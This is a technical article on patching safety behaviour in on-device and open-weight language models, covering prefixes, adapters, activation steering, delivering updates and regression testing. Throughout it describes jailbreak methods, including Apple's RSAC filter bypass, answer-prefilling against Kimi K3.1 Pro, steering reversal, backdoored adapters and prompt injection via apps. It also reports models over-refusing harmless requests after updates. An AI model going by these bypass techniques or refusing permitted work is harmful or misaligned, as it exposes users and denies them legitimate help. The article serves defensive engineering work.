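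The toxicity patch's effect on general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 45.7% to 45.1% and barely changed Llama-3-8B's. Aya-23's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its score in computer security fell by 14 points. Aya-23 also had the largest drop in toxicity, so the patch may have been stronger than necessary.

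The study's sample answers suggest that automatic scores can miss poor responses. One patch was meant to stop Vicuna-7B from assuming people's gender, and the patched model used no gendered words in the test. But when the researchers gave it one sentence about a friend who likes gray and another about a friend who likes collecting, it described both friends as "very social and outgoing" and continued in nearly the same words, without mentioning gray or collecting. Both answers would get full marks on a test that counts pronouns, and they might on a measure of fluency too.

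### Harmful requests and jailbreaks

Arif and colleagues also trained prefixes to make models refuse harmful requests. They tested these prefixes on the three compliant models, which had still given unsafe answers 28% to 57% of the time with a written instruction. With the trained prefix, none of the models gave an unsafe answer to any of the 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The models were compressed to four bits per weight, so a prefix can work on compressed models like those on phones.

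The researchers then tried three jailbreak methods on 100 other requests. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request. A simplified version of an attack called GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. The third method uses templates from the JailbreakChat website. All three succeeded every time on the unpatched models and on models with only a written safety instruction, but never on models with the trained prefix.

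The perfect refusal scores don't show that the patched models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal patches were trained only on harmful prompts and refusals, and the study doesn't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. A prefix that made a model refuse everything would have received the same scores. The MMLU results don't rule this out, because they come from the toxicity patches.

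The fluency figures are also odd. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a reference model can predict the text more easily. For each of the three models, the patched version and the safer model it imitated have the same perplexity to four decimal places, such as 9.0158 for both versions of Gemma. This could happen if the two gave identical refusals to every request, but the sample refusals in the paper differ by a few words. One set of figures may be a copying mistake.

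The jailbreak tests were also fairly weak. PAIR had only five tries per request, whereas an attacker with a copy of the model and its prefix can make thousands. The paper describes stronger adaptive attacks as an open question. The models it tested date from 2023 and 2024 and, without the prefix, complied with most plain harmful requests. A current phone model already refuses most of those, so its maker would want a prefix that stops the jailbreaks that still work, and the study doesn't show that a prefix can do this.

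Another disadvantage of a fixed prefix is that it goes before every input, including harmless ones. *Sysformer* (2025) describes a trained module that adapts the system prompt to each request without changing the model. In principle, this could produce a strong safety prompt for a suspicious request and a mild one for a recipe request, but the module has to distinguish between them, and a jailbreak may cause it to misclassify the request.

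There is better evidence that LoRA can reduce jailbreaks without ruining a model. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, and compared this with retraining all the weights on the same data. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and the success rate of attacks from WildJailbreak, one of three jailbreak collections they used.

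| Model | Attack success: original | With LoRA | All weights retrained | MMLU: original | With LoRA | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 7.80% | 0.05% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 7.15% | 0.00% | 56.8% | 53.4% | 6.3% |

Retraining all the weights stopped nearly every attack, but it also made two of the models almost useless. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so a model that scores 9% or 6% is usually failing to answer. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that these models often refused harmless requests. The adapters stopped somewhat fewer attacks but preserved most of the models' knowledge. Scores for open-ended conversation also barely changed on Qwen and Llama, so the adapters can't have made those models refuse requests in general. They could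 still have made the models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, which an operator should test separately.

The researchers explain the difference by comparing the directions in which $W$ and $BA$ transform their inputs. The safety adapter worked mostly in directions at right angles to the ones the original weights use most, so it interfered little with existing abilities. Adapters trained on code and finance overlapped more with the original weights' main directions. The safety adapter's low interference fits the LoRA formula, since an adapter that responds only to patterns associated with harmful requests adds nothing when those patterns are absent.

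Preference training was less effective than imitation in this study. On Qwen, an adapter trained on preference pairs left the WildJailbreak success rate at 29.4%, compared with 7.8% for one trained to imitate safe answers. The opposite happened with toxicity, perhaps because refusals are short and similar, while a polite continuation of an abusive text has to be different every time. An engineer fixing a jailbreak can reasonably try imitation first.

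### Why patches don't simply add up

Separately trained prefixes combine poorly, unlike software patches, which customers can usually install one after another. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix to reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B and another to reduce gendered language, then tried three ways of combining them.

| Configuration | Toxic rate | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 66% |
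| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
| Stacked patches | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on each problem in turn, with replay | 58% | 3% |
| The same without replay | 58% | 9% |

The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 answers was toxic. This is a strict measure. If every answer had the same independent chance of being toxic, a 2.2% chance would produce a rate of 43%, and a 6.8% chance would produce 83%. The gender patch alone had a toxic rate of zero, but its text was so repetitive that the researchers don't count this as an improvement.

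Averaging the prefixes removed all the protection against toxicity. The prefixes were trained separately, so row 12 in one may do something different from row 12 in the other, and their average may do neither. A model's output also isn't a linear function of the prefix, so the average of two prefixes that each work well may do nothing useful.

To stack the patches, the researchers kept the toxicity prefix fixed, trained a second prefix with the first in place, and put both before the input. Half of the second prefix's training examples were about toxicity, but it still removed most of the first one's effect. Attention may be part of the reason. Each layer updates a token's list of numbers partly with a weighted average over that token and the positions before it, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the first prefix receives 40% of the weight. If a second prefix adds the same amount before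 the weights are rescaled, the first one's share falls to $0.4/1.4$, or 29%. The second prefix also changes the numbers that later layers receive, so the first no longer operates under the conditions in which it was trained.

Training a single prefix on one problem after the other worked best, although it also lost some of the improvement on toxicity. Mixing examples from the old problem into the new training, called "replay", should help the model retain the earlier fix. Replay reduced gendered language from 9% to 3% and made the text more fluent, but the toxic rate was 58% with or without it.

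The results got worse when the researchers tried to fix a third problem, compliance with harmful requests. Sequential training raised the share of these requests that got safe answers from 10% with no patch to 94%, but the toxic rate rose to 85%. The stacked version refused every harmful request but had a toxic rate of 93%. Averaging all three prefixes gave a toxic rate of 99%, and only 8% of harmful requests got a safe answer.

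The paper's conclusion nevertheless claims that "simple concatenation composes specialists into multi-risk patches." Stacking is the closest method to concatenation in the paper's results, and an appendix concludes that none of the current methods tested can keep all the old fixes while adding new ones. The appendix is more believable because it has the measurements. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because the paper's main toxicity results give the Llama-2-7B patch a toxic rate of 12.5%, not 43%, apparently on the same benchmark and with the same number of answers per prompt.

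LoRA adapters can interfere with one another too. Adding two of them to the same matrix gives $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, which looks harmless, but each adapter changes the numbers that reach the next layer, where the other adapter has learned to expect something else. The problem seems smaller when every fix has the same aim. Mou and colleagues divided 15 kinds of jailbreak into three groups and used one new group in each of three rounds of LoRA training. The WildJailbreak success rate fell in every round:

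| Model | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 32.55% | 21.70% | 14.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 10.80% | 5.75% | 1.50% |

Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one percentage point in total for both models. The final success rates were still higher than the 7.80% and 0.45% that the researchers achieved with a single round of training, although the amount of data may have differed.

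An operator should therefore keep the training examples for every earlier fix and, when a new jailbreak appears, train a fresh prefix or adapter on all of them together. Arif and colleagues didn't test this, but it avoids both stacking and the loss that comes from training on one problem after another. The new file can then replace the old one, so each device loads only one patch. Before release, the operator needs to rerun all the old safety tests, including those for problems that seem unrelated to the new one.

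### Activation steering

An operator with access to the layers can also use activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it answers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction associated with some behavior, such as refusing, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The operator finds $v$ by running contrasting prompts through the model and comparing the resulting values of $h$. This doesn't require training the model and adds no tokens.

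*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used harmful and harmless prompts to find a safety direction in nine open-weight models. It kept only the largest components of that direction, about 5% of the total, because adjusting all of them added little safety and made answers to ordinary questions worse. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmful prompts that failed rose from 69% to 99% on Llama-3-8B, and from 53% to 80% on Phi-3-mini, which is small enough for a phone. Answers to ordinary questions were about as good as before. The results for two other small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, are identical in almost every column, so at least one set is probably wrong.

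The same file can do harm if someone changes the sign of $\alpha$. Shen and colleagues found that a negative $\alpha$ made the models less safe than they had been without steering.

Steering can also weaken safety when the operator's aim is reasonable. For example, an engineer might steer a model toward compliance because a prefix has made it too cautious. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, tested five ways of doing this on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. With one method, designed to preserve proper refusals, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100% of difficult harmless prompts, up from 43%. Its safety score on plain harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but when jailbreaks were added to those requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.30. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method.

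A simple model of refusal shows how this can happen. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, suppose that a model calculates something like a harmfulness score $w \cdot h$ and refuses when it is high enough. Steering changes the score to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The last term is the same for every prompt. Suppose the model refuses when the score is above 0, a plain harmful request scores 3, and the same request inside a jailbreak scores 0.5. If steering lowers every score by 1, the model still refuses the plain request but now answers the jailbroken one. A test with only plain requests would miss this. The jailbreak's lower score matches what Goyal and Daumé found in Qwen-2.5-7B, where requests with jailbreaks produced internal activity much closer to that of harmless prompts.

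Steering that has nothing to do with refusals can also weaken them. Xiong and colleagues steered models toward writing JSON, a format that software can read easily. On Llama-2-7B, this increased the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded from 0% to 11.5%, and from 77% to 89% with an automated jailbreak. They found that steering had its largest effect on the first few tokens, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help, and an answer that begins with a JSON bracket skips the apology that usually begins a refusal.

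Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a steering vector like any other patch, with and without jailbreaks, and repeating the tests whenever its strength or position changes. They also had some early success including harmful prompts in the data used to calculate the vector.

Ordinary adapters need the same care because they can make a model better at some task but worse at refusing. *CSULoRA* (2026) corrects such adapters without any retraining. It splits the adapter's change to the weights into components according to how much they overlap with directions associated with safety, then calculates a corrected adapter. The operator needs both the original model and its safety-trained version.

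An adapter from a stranger could also contain a backdoor, and some people share adapters made to remove refusals. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses steering to restore refusals in a suspicious adapter without knowing what triggers the backdoor. This made five backdoor attacks on three models less successful, but the method relies on a trustworthy base model. It is safer for operators not to load a stranger's adapter unless they need it.

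### What Apple and Google allow

Apple designed its on-device models to use adapters, which plug into the model's layers, so one shared model could do many jobs. Between 2025 and 2026, app developers could also train their own adapters. Apple suggested using one when a model had to follow a specific style, format or policy. It estimated that a basic task would need 100 to 1,000 examples and a complex one more than 5,000. A homework app, for example, could have trained an adapter to refuse dangerous requests disguised as stories. Apple told developers to test each adapter for safety and to keep adapters on a server, so each device could download only the one that matched its model.

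The main drawback of adapters as a safety fix was that the developer had to train and test a new one whenever Apple changed the weights. Version 27 no longer supports developers' adapters, so when a user updates, the homework app loses its adapter and gets a different model on the same day. The new model may not have the old weakness, but the developer has to check, and can fix any remaining problem only with prompts, filters or a different model.

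Apple has made the last option easier. Since June 2026, its framework has let developers use other on-device models through the same programming interface as Apple's own. A developer who supplies the weights can choose software that loads adapters and can decide when the weights change. But a model with 3 billion weights takes up about 1.5 gigabytes at four bits each, and every app that included its own model would need separate space for it on the phone. Apple still uses adapters in its own products, for example to edit images, so the change restricts app developers more than it restricts Apple.

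Google trains the adapters for Gemini Nano's built-in features itself. Chang, Huang and Yan (2025), in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, explain that Google tests each feature in every supported language, using human raters, language models and statistical measures. If the results aren't good enough, Google trains a LoRA adapter for that feature and ships the adapter with the feature's API. Google aims for features such as summarization and proofreading to work equally well on every version of Gemini Nano.

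Under this arrangement, app developers don't have to train anything. The announcement discusses quality rather than jailbreaks, but Google already puts safety data in its LoRA blocks, so it could presumably add examples of a new attack. But with separate adapters for summarization, proofreading, rewriting and image description on three versions of the model, a single new jailbreak could require Google to retrain and test 12 adapters.

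## Delivering a fix to devices and checking its side effects

A new filter or adapter helps only the devices that receive it, and delivery to phones can take months. The update can also break working features. Apple had both problems after security researchers bypassed the safeguards of its on-device model in 2025.

### The RSAC attack and Apple's response

*Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, describes an attack that got past both the filters and the refusals of Apple's on-device model. It combined two known techniques. One was a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model carry out whatever task the attacker attaches to it. The other used a feature of Unicode, the standard for encoding text, to disguise the output from the filters. The combination worked on 76 of 100 random prompts, so the true success rate was probably between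 67% and 83%.

The main danger was prompt injection in other companies' apps. An attacker who controlled the model inside a fitness app, for example, might have been able to reach the user's health data. RSAC estimated that at least 200 million devices could run Apple's AI features by December 2025, but that only 100,000 to 1 million people used apps that exposed them to the attack. The second estimate is rough because the researchers counted reviews of the apps that Apple had highlighted and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. They saw no sign that criminals had used the attack.

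RSAC told Apple about the attack on October 15, 2025, and reports that the protections arrived in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Apple released both 160 days later, on March 24, 2026 (*About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4*, 2026; *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4*, 2026). Apple doesn't discuss security problems before a patch is available, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time Apple spent making the fix, testing it, or waiting for a scheduled release.

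It also isn't clear which layer Apple changed. RSAC says only that Apple hardened the affected systems. Apple's security notes for the two releases list dozens of fixes, but none mentions RSAC or the on-device model. Apple told app developers that version 26.4 contained a new model and improved filters, and that the filter change was meant to block harmless content less often. That is nearly the opposite of hardening, although one update could do both. The protection could have come from the new weights, from the filters, or from a step that cleans up unusual characters before the filters read the text.

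Whether a filter or the new weights stopped the attack affects how long the fix will last. If a filter now recognizes this particular disguise, another may get through. If the new weights stopped the attack, the gibberish string may have failed only because the researchers found it using the old model, and a new search could produce one that works. RSAC gives no success rate for the attack on 26.4. Someone with two phones could learn more by running the attack on 26.3 and 26.4, because Apple's software returns different errors when a filter blocks a request and when the model refuses.

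### Ways to deliver a fix

A full system update can replace anything, including the weights, but it is also the largest kind of update. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has released macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) puts the download at around 7.15 gigabytes on a Mac with an Apple chip, which takes about 48 minutes at 20 megabits per second. The fix reaches a device only after the rest of the release is ready and the owner installs the update.

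Apple also delivers smaller fixes between releases through a channel called Background Security Improvements. Nagoya University's *Security Information for macOS, iOS, iPadOS* (2026) reported on March 18 that one was available for version 26.3.1, six days before 26.4 came out. Apple could perhaps use this channel to update a model's filters, but there is no public evidence that it has.

Packaging filters separately is a more promising way to update them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) found that a Mac running macOS 15.5 loaded 23 sealed disk images after starting up, nearly all of them for AI features, totaling 7.2 gigabytes. Their file names suggest that one contains the base model, which has 3 billion weights, others support tasks such as replying to mail, and two contain safety filters, one of which covers generated code. Apple had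 installed the disk images as part of a macOS update, but the article concludes that Apple could also update them separately. In principle, then, Apple could replace a filter without resending the base model's weights.

Apple also seems to package its overrides list, which it can use to block particular terms, separately. In the forum thread *Foundation Model Framework*, developers posted error messages that list the overrides and the model catalog as separate sets of downloadable files. A list of terms is small enough to send to every device within days. But outsiders decrypted Apple's override files in 2025, so the company has to assume that attackers will read each new version. A list of terms would also do little against RSAC's attack, whose disguise is meant to defeat filters that look for particular words.

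Separate downloads can also cause problems. AppleInsider reported in June 2025 that Apple's AI features stopped working for a few hours because an update to them wasn't reaching devices. The failure may have affected only devices running test versions of the system. A device should therefore keep using its old files until the new ones have fully downloaded.

App developers who rely on a phone's built-in model can change only their own prompts and checks. They can deliver these changes in an app update or, more quickly, from a server. Apple points out that a server also lets developers try a new prompt on a small group of people and return to the old one if the new one causes problems.

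The fastest fix is a switch on a server that turns a feature off. The app checks the switch when it starts, so the developer can stop an attack within hours on every device that is online. A device without a connection keeps its last setting. Employers have a similar tool for the phones and computers they manage. Apple's *IntelligenceSettings* describes a configuration that lets administrators control the AI features remotely, but the configuration requires version 26.4, so administrators could not use it on devices that still lacked the RSAC fix in the weeks after that fix.

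### Signatures and forced downgrades

A device needs proof that an update comes from the vendor, since otherwise an attacker could send it a filter that blocks nothing. The vendor calculates a hash of the update file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key.

An ordinary signature doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version, because last year's filter carries a valid signature too. Apple therefore has its server approve each installation of the operating system. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that the device sends the server a hash for each part of the software, its own unique chip number and a random number that it uses only once. If Apple still permits that version, the server returns something like

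$$\text{authorization} = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{software}),\ \text{ECID},\ n\big)$$

where $k$ is Apple's secret key, $H$ calculates the hashes, ECID is the chip number and $n$ is the random number. An attacker who copies an old system from another phone has an authorization with the wrong ECID. One who saved the server's reply from last year has the wrong $n$. The price, as Apple notes, is that the device always needs a connection to Apple to update, so a phone that stays offline can't receive a fix on a memory stick.

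Downgrade protection sometimes fails. In macOS 26.4, Apple fixed a downgrade flaw on Intel Macs that could have let an app access sensitive data. Those Macs don't run Apple's on-device model, but a similar flaw on a phone could let an attacker restore an old filter and its weaknesses.

More simply, the maker of a small app can put a version number inside each signed filter file. The app stores the highest number it has installed and rejects any file with a lower one. This works against an attacker who can tamper with downloads, but someone with full control of the device can erase the stored number.

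### Going back to the old version

Vendors themselves sometimes need to go back to an older version, which conflicts with downgrade protection. They usually solve this by releasing the old contents under a new version number. If version 7 of a filter blocks half of all recipes, the vendor can publish version 8 with the contents of version 6.

Google's AICore keeps both the old and new versions of a model for up to three days after an update, so it can return to the old one immediately if the new one encounters an error, according to 9to5Google's *Google explains why Android AICore occasionally takes up more storage*. Without the old copy, the phone would have to download gigabytes again to go back. Android Authority adds that the phone deletes the old model once it has confirmed that the new one is stable.

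Three days is probably enough to notice crashes and damaged files, but it is short for a safety problem. Users have to notice that a feature refuses too much and complain to the app's developer, who then has to complain to Google. By then most phones will have deleted the old model.

Developers on Apple's devices can't return to an earlier model version. An Apple engineer confirmed in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that developers can't keep an app on a particular version or check which one is running. They can only infer it from the version of the operating system.

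Rolling back an update also restores the weakness it fixed. If the vendor packages the filter, the adapters and the weights separately, it can withdraw only the part that causes the side effects. If it ships them together, it has to either accept the side effects or let the jailbreak work again.

### How many devices stay exposed

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a fix is meant for 200 million devices. Ten percent of them never update, and half of the remaining unpatched devices update every 30 days. The number still exposed $t$ days after release, in millions, is

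$$E(t) = 200\left(0.1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-t/30}\right)$$

| Days after release | Devices still exposed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 100% |
| 30 | 110 million | 55% |
| 60 | 65 million | 32.5% |
| 90 | 42.5 million | 21.3% |
| 180 | 22.8 million | 11.4% |

After 90 days, 42.5 million devices are exposed, and 20 million of them will never update. From then on, encouraging people to install updates sooner helps less and less.

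The same example can show how much the wait before release matters. If all 200 million devices were vulnerable for 160 days, that makes 32 billion device-days of exposure. The first 90 days after release add

$$\int_0^{90} E(t)\,dt = 20 \times 90 + 180 \times \frac{30}{\ln 2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right) \approx 8{,}600 \text{ million}$$

or 8.6 billion. Nearly four-fifths of the exposure therefore comes before the fix exists on any device. A vendor that could send a new filter after 30 days, instead of a complete update after 160, would avoid 26 billion device-days.

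The most dangerous of these days came after RSAC published its account, when anyone could read how the attack worked and devices without the update were the easiest targets. Before the release, as far as RSAC knows, nobody else was using the attack. Few of the devices without the update would have had a vulnerable app, though. If RSAC's estimated 100,000 to 1 million users are spread evenly across devices, about 21,000 to 210,000 of them would have had one of the 42.5 million exposed devices.

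Real adoption figures are fairly close to the example. TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), which draws on apps that use the company's analytics, puts iOS 26.4's share at over 55% in the first half of May, 38 to 52 days after its release. The formula gives 53–63% for that period. The next version, 26.5, reached just under 80% by late July, compared with about 84% from the formula. That comparison leaves out phones on other versions that presumably also had the fix. The match is partly luck, since the sample includes phones too old for Apple's AI features.

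People adopt a major version more slowly. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (2026) gives Apple's count for June 7, 2026, almost nine months after iOS 26 came out. Of the iPhones introduced in the previous four years, 86% ran iOS 26, 11% ran iOS 18 and 3% ran something older. 9to5Mac had earlier reported that 74% were on iOS 26 after 150 days, whereas the formula predicts 87%. Adoption of iOS 27, launched in September, has also taken time. TelemetryDeck's figures for the end of October put versions 27.0 and 27.2 together at about 40%, and Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*, found 61% in early December with a different tracker. A fix that comes only with a new major version will therefore leave more people exposed for longer.

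Some people who don't update are safe from a particular attack because their software is too old for it. Apple opened its model to other companies' apps in version 26.0, so the apps that worried RSAC couldn't use the model on a phone with iOS 18. The vulnerable users were those on versions 26.0 to 26.3.

Vendors can also send fixes to people who stay on an older system. Apple released iOS 18.7.7 for the previous generation on the same day as iOS 26.4. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) records that the company made the update available to more devices eight days later, so that automatic updates would protect them from a set of web attacks. Apple could update an old model's filters the same way, which would help owners who avoid a new version because they dislike it or lack the storage.

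### Reports of new refusals

Soon after 26.4 came out, app developers reported that the new model refused harmless requests. In *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, a developer on Apple's forum wrote that the model now apologized and refused prompts that had never failed, even when it only had to answer yes or no. Another developer, whose app turns transcribed speech into structured data, reported that refusals had risen from near zero to roughly 30% of requests.

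The thread *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* describes an app that builds dashboards about a subject from web articles. Its developer wrote that the app had worked well on 26.3, but that the new model rejected almost every topic, including "MIT Innovation." Making the prompts milder helped only with very simple topics. A second developer had the same problem and switched the affected features to a different model.

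Similar complaints followed during testing of iOS 27. In the thread *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app reported that the second beta refused every prompt. The app wrote short summaries of users' glucose and menstrual cycle data, and the same code had worked on the same device with iOS 26. Loosening the filters made no difference, and the error indicated a refusal by the model. The developer suspected that medical words such as "progesterone" triggered the refusals. A second developer described frequent refusals in a journaling app that still worked on iOS 26.

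These reports come from people who had the problem, and nobody has measured how common it was across all apps. Apple may also have fixed it before the final release of iOS 27. Complaints about too much blocking began in 2025, well before the RSAC fix, and a reply from Apple's side that year in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* promised fewer false positives. There is no evidence that the RSAC fix caused the new refusals. Apple changed the entire model in the same update, which makes the cause hard to find and also meant that no user could have the protection without the new model.

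Developers disagree about which layer was responsible. One blamed an overly strict safety classifier. But the first report includes the response, a one-sentence, 11-token apology returned with an error that indicates a refusal. The apology looks more like the model's own output. If so, adjusting the classifier wouldn't solve the problem.

One workaround that developers exchanged was to tell the model that it is a data extractor, and an Apple employee similarly suggested giving it a clear role. Another was to repeat a refused request with a slightly different randomness setting, which one developer said worked about 80% of the time. At that rate, one retry would cut a 30% refusal rate to 6%. If a jailbreak attempt is equally borderline, an app that retries automatically repeats the attempt for the attacker. Developers who use automatic retries should run their attack tests with them switched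 on.

Over-refusal can also weaken security. If an update makes a model refuse so often that an app becomes useless, the app's users may avoid the next update, and its developer may switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Checks before release

A vendor can find most of these problems by comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs.

| Check | What to run | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
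| Attacks | The new jailbreak, variations on it, and all earlier ones | An old attack works again |
| Harmless requests | Ordinary prompts, sensitive but legitimate ones, and prompts that resemble the attack | The new version refuses or blocks more of them |
| Task quality | The product's real tasks, such as summaries, yes-or-no answers and structured data | Answers get worse or no longer fit the required format |
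| Languages | All three sets in each supported language | One language does much worse than the rest |
| Device classes | All three sets on each model size and type of chip | A fix works on one model and fails on another |
| Staged rollout | The finished update on a small share of devices | Crashes, errors or complaints rise |

Since both versions answer the same prompts, the tester can concentrate on the ones whose result changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless prompts, the new version refuses 12 that the old one answered and answers 2 that the old one refused. The refusal rate has risen by only one percentage point, which looks like noise. But if the two versions were equally strict, each of the 14 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of 12 or more new refusals would be

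$$\frac{\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{106}{16{,}384} \approx 0.6\%$$

The increase is therefore probably real.

A small test is enough to detect a problem as large as the ones developers reported. If an updated model refuses 30% of an app's requests, a test with 10 different harmless prompts has a 97% chance of showing at least one refusal. An app developer can run such a test in minutes on each beta. Apple's *Hello Developer* (2026) mentions a Python tool that gives access to the model on a Mac, which makes larger tests easier to automate. Developers have to save the old model's answers before updating, because they can't easily run it afterward.

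The harmless set should reflect what the product's users ask about. A vendor that tests only with recipes and travel plans won't discover that the model refuses to discuss glucose. The set should also include requests for data in a fixed format, since several of the reports after 26.4 involved them. Vendors could ask app developers to contribute prompts, with invented data replacing any customer data.

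Averages can hide a failure in one language. If a product supports 20 languages and the refusal rate in one jumps from 1% to 20%, the average over all languages rises only from 1% to 1.95%. The vendor also needs to test attacks in each language, because a filter that detects a jailbreak in English may miss its translation. These tests have to be repeated for each device class, so three sets of prompts in 20 languages on the two on-device models of iOS 27 give 120 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about six of these would look worse by chance, so the tester should repeat any failed comparison with new prompts before delaying the release.

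Staging the rollout catches problems that the tests missed. The vendor might send the update to 1% of devices for three days and to 10% for four more before releasing it to everyone. In the illustrative example, a week's delay adds at most 1.4 billion device-days of exposure, about 4% of what had already accumulated. This small increase is acceptable unless criminals are already using the attack. Staging also lets attackers among the first 1% study the new filter while the other 99% of devices still lack it. For an urgent fix, a vendor can shorten the stages to a few hours and watch mainly for crashes.

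### Monitoring without seeing prompts

The vendor of a private on-device model can't sample conversations to check an update, but it can collect counts that reveal little about any user. The simplest is the number of devices on each version. Apple bases its published adoption figures on devices that use the App Store, so it can measure how far a fix has spread without reading any prompts.

App developers can count refusals and filter blocks separately, and send only daily totals for each system version and language. If refusals jump on the new version but not the old one, that suggests the update caused the increase. A change in user behavior or the spread of a new jailbreak is a more likely cause when filter blocks jump on both versions.

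Even a count can be sensitive when it comes from one person's health app. A technique called randomized response hides the individual answers. Once a day, each device answers the question "Did the model refuse a request today?" With probability one-half it reports the truth, and otherwise it reports yes or no at random. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true. If a share $p$ of devices really had a refusal, the share that report yes is

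$$r = \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{4} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 2r - \frac{1}{2}$$

If the true rate is 1%, an estimate from 100,000 devices will usually be within about half a percentage point of it. With 1,000 devices the margin is more than five points, which is still small enough to reveal a jump to 30%. Small apps can therefore use the method to detect severe problems, but only a large vendor has enough devices to detect a slight change in one language.

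Counts can show that something is wrong, but to find out what, the vendor needs examples that people choose to send. In the threads about 26.4, Apple's staff asked developers for their prompts, the output format and an input that failed but should have worked. Apple's *Foundation Models* forum recommends sending such feedback through Xcode, the company's programming tool. These reports will probably come mainly from developers whose apps have stopped working, and seldom from users who gave up on a feature.

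None of these methods reveals a successful jailbreak, because the filter passes it, the model answers it, and every counter records an ordinary request. To find out whether a fix still works, the vendor has to run attacks itself. It can keep at least one phone for each combination of model and system version still in wide use, and try newly published jailbreaks on these phones every day. It can also reward researchers who report unpublished attacks.

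## Keeping safeguards on open-weight copies

Apple can send a new filter to an iPhone, and the phone's security makes that filter hard to remove. The developer of an open-weight model loses this kind of control as soon as people download the weights. The developer can still publish a fix, but each operator decides whether to install it and how long to keep it.

### How operators can get out of a fix

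The simplest way to decline a fix is to ignore it, since the old copy works as well as before. An operator who runs the weights can also delete a filter, replace the system prompt or leave out an adapter. The only safeguard left is then the model's own tendency to refuse, which the operator can also get around.

One way to get around a model's safeguards is to write the start of its answer. Most chatbot users can't do this, but someone who runs the weights can start the answer with any text. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a model whose answer seems to begin by complying with a request tends to keep complying.

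The operator can also change the weights, either by retraining the model to stop refusing or by editing some weights directly. Filters don't prevent this. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that guard models remain useful while a model is in service but can't stop anyone from modifying it.

Operators sometimes weaken refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore repeat its attack tests afterward, even if it never meant to change the safeguards.

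### Tests of two Kimi models

Kimi K3 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, are very large open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of K3.1 Pro. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. They used the same short text every time, so an attacker who obtains that text needs no further skill.

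The wording of the opening matters a great deal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a generic opening raised the attack success rate on a Llama model with 8 billion weights only from 13% to 20% on one set of requests. FAR.AI's team needed about 150 minutes to develop a similar attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer that tries one careless opening could easily conclude that its model resists this type of attack.

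Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the older model in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to exploit software flaws or attack a simulated company network. The assessment mentions no jailbreak, so K3 apparently attempted these tasks when simply asked to.

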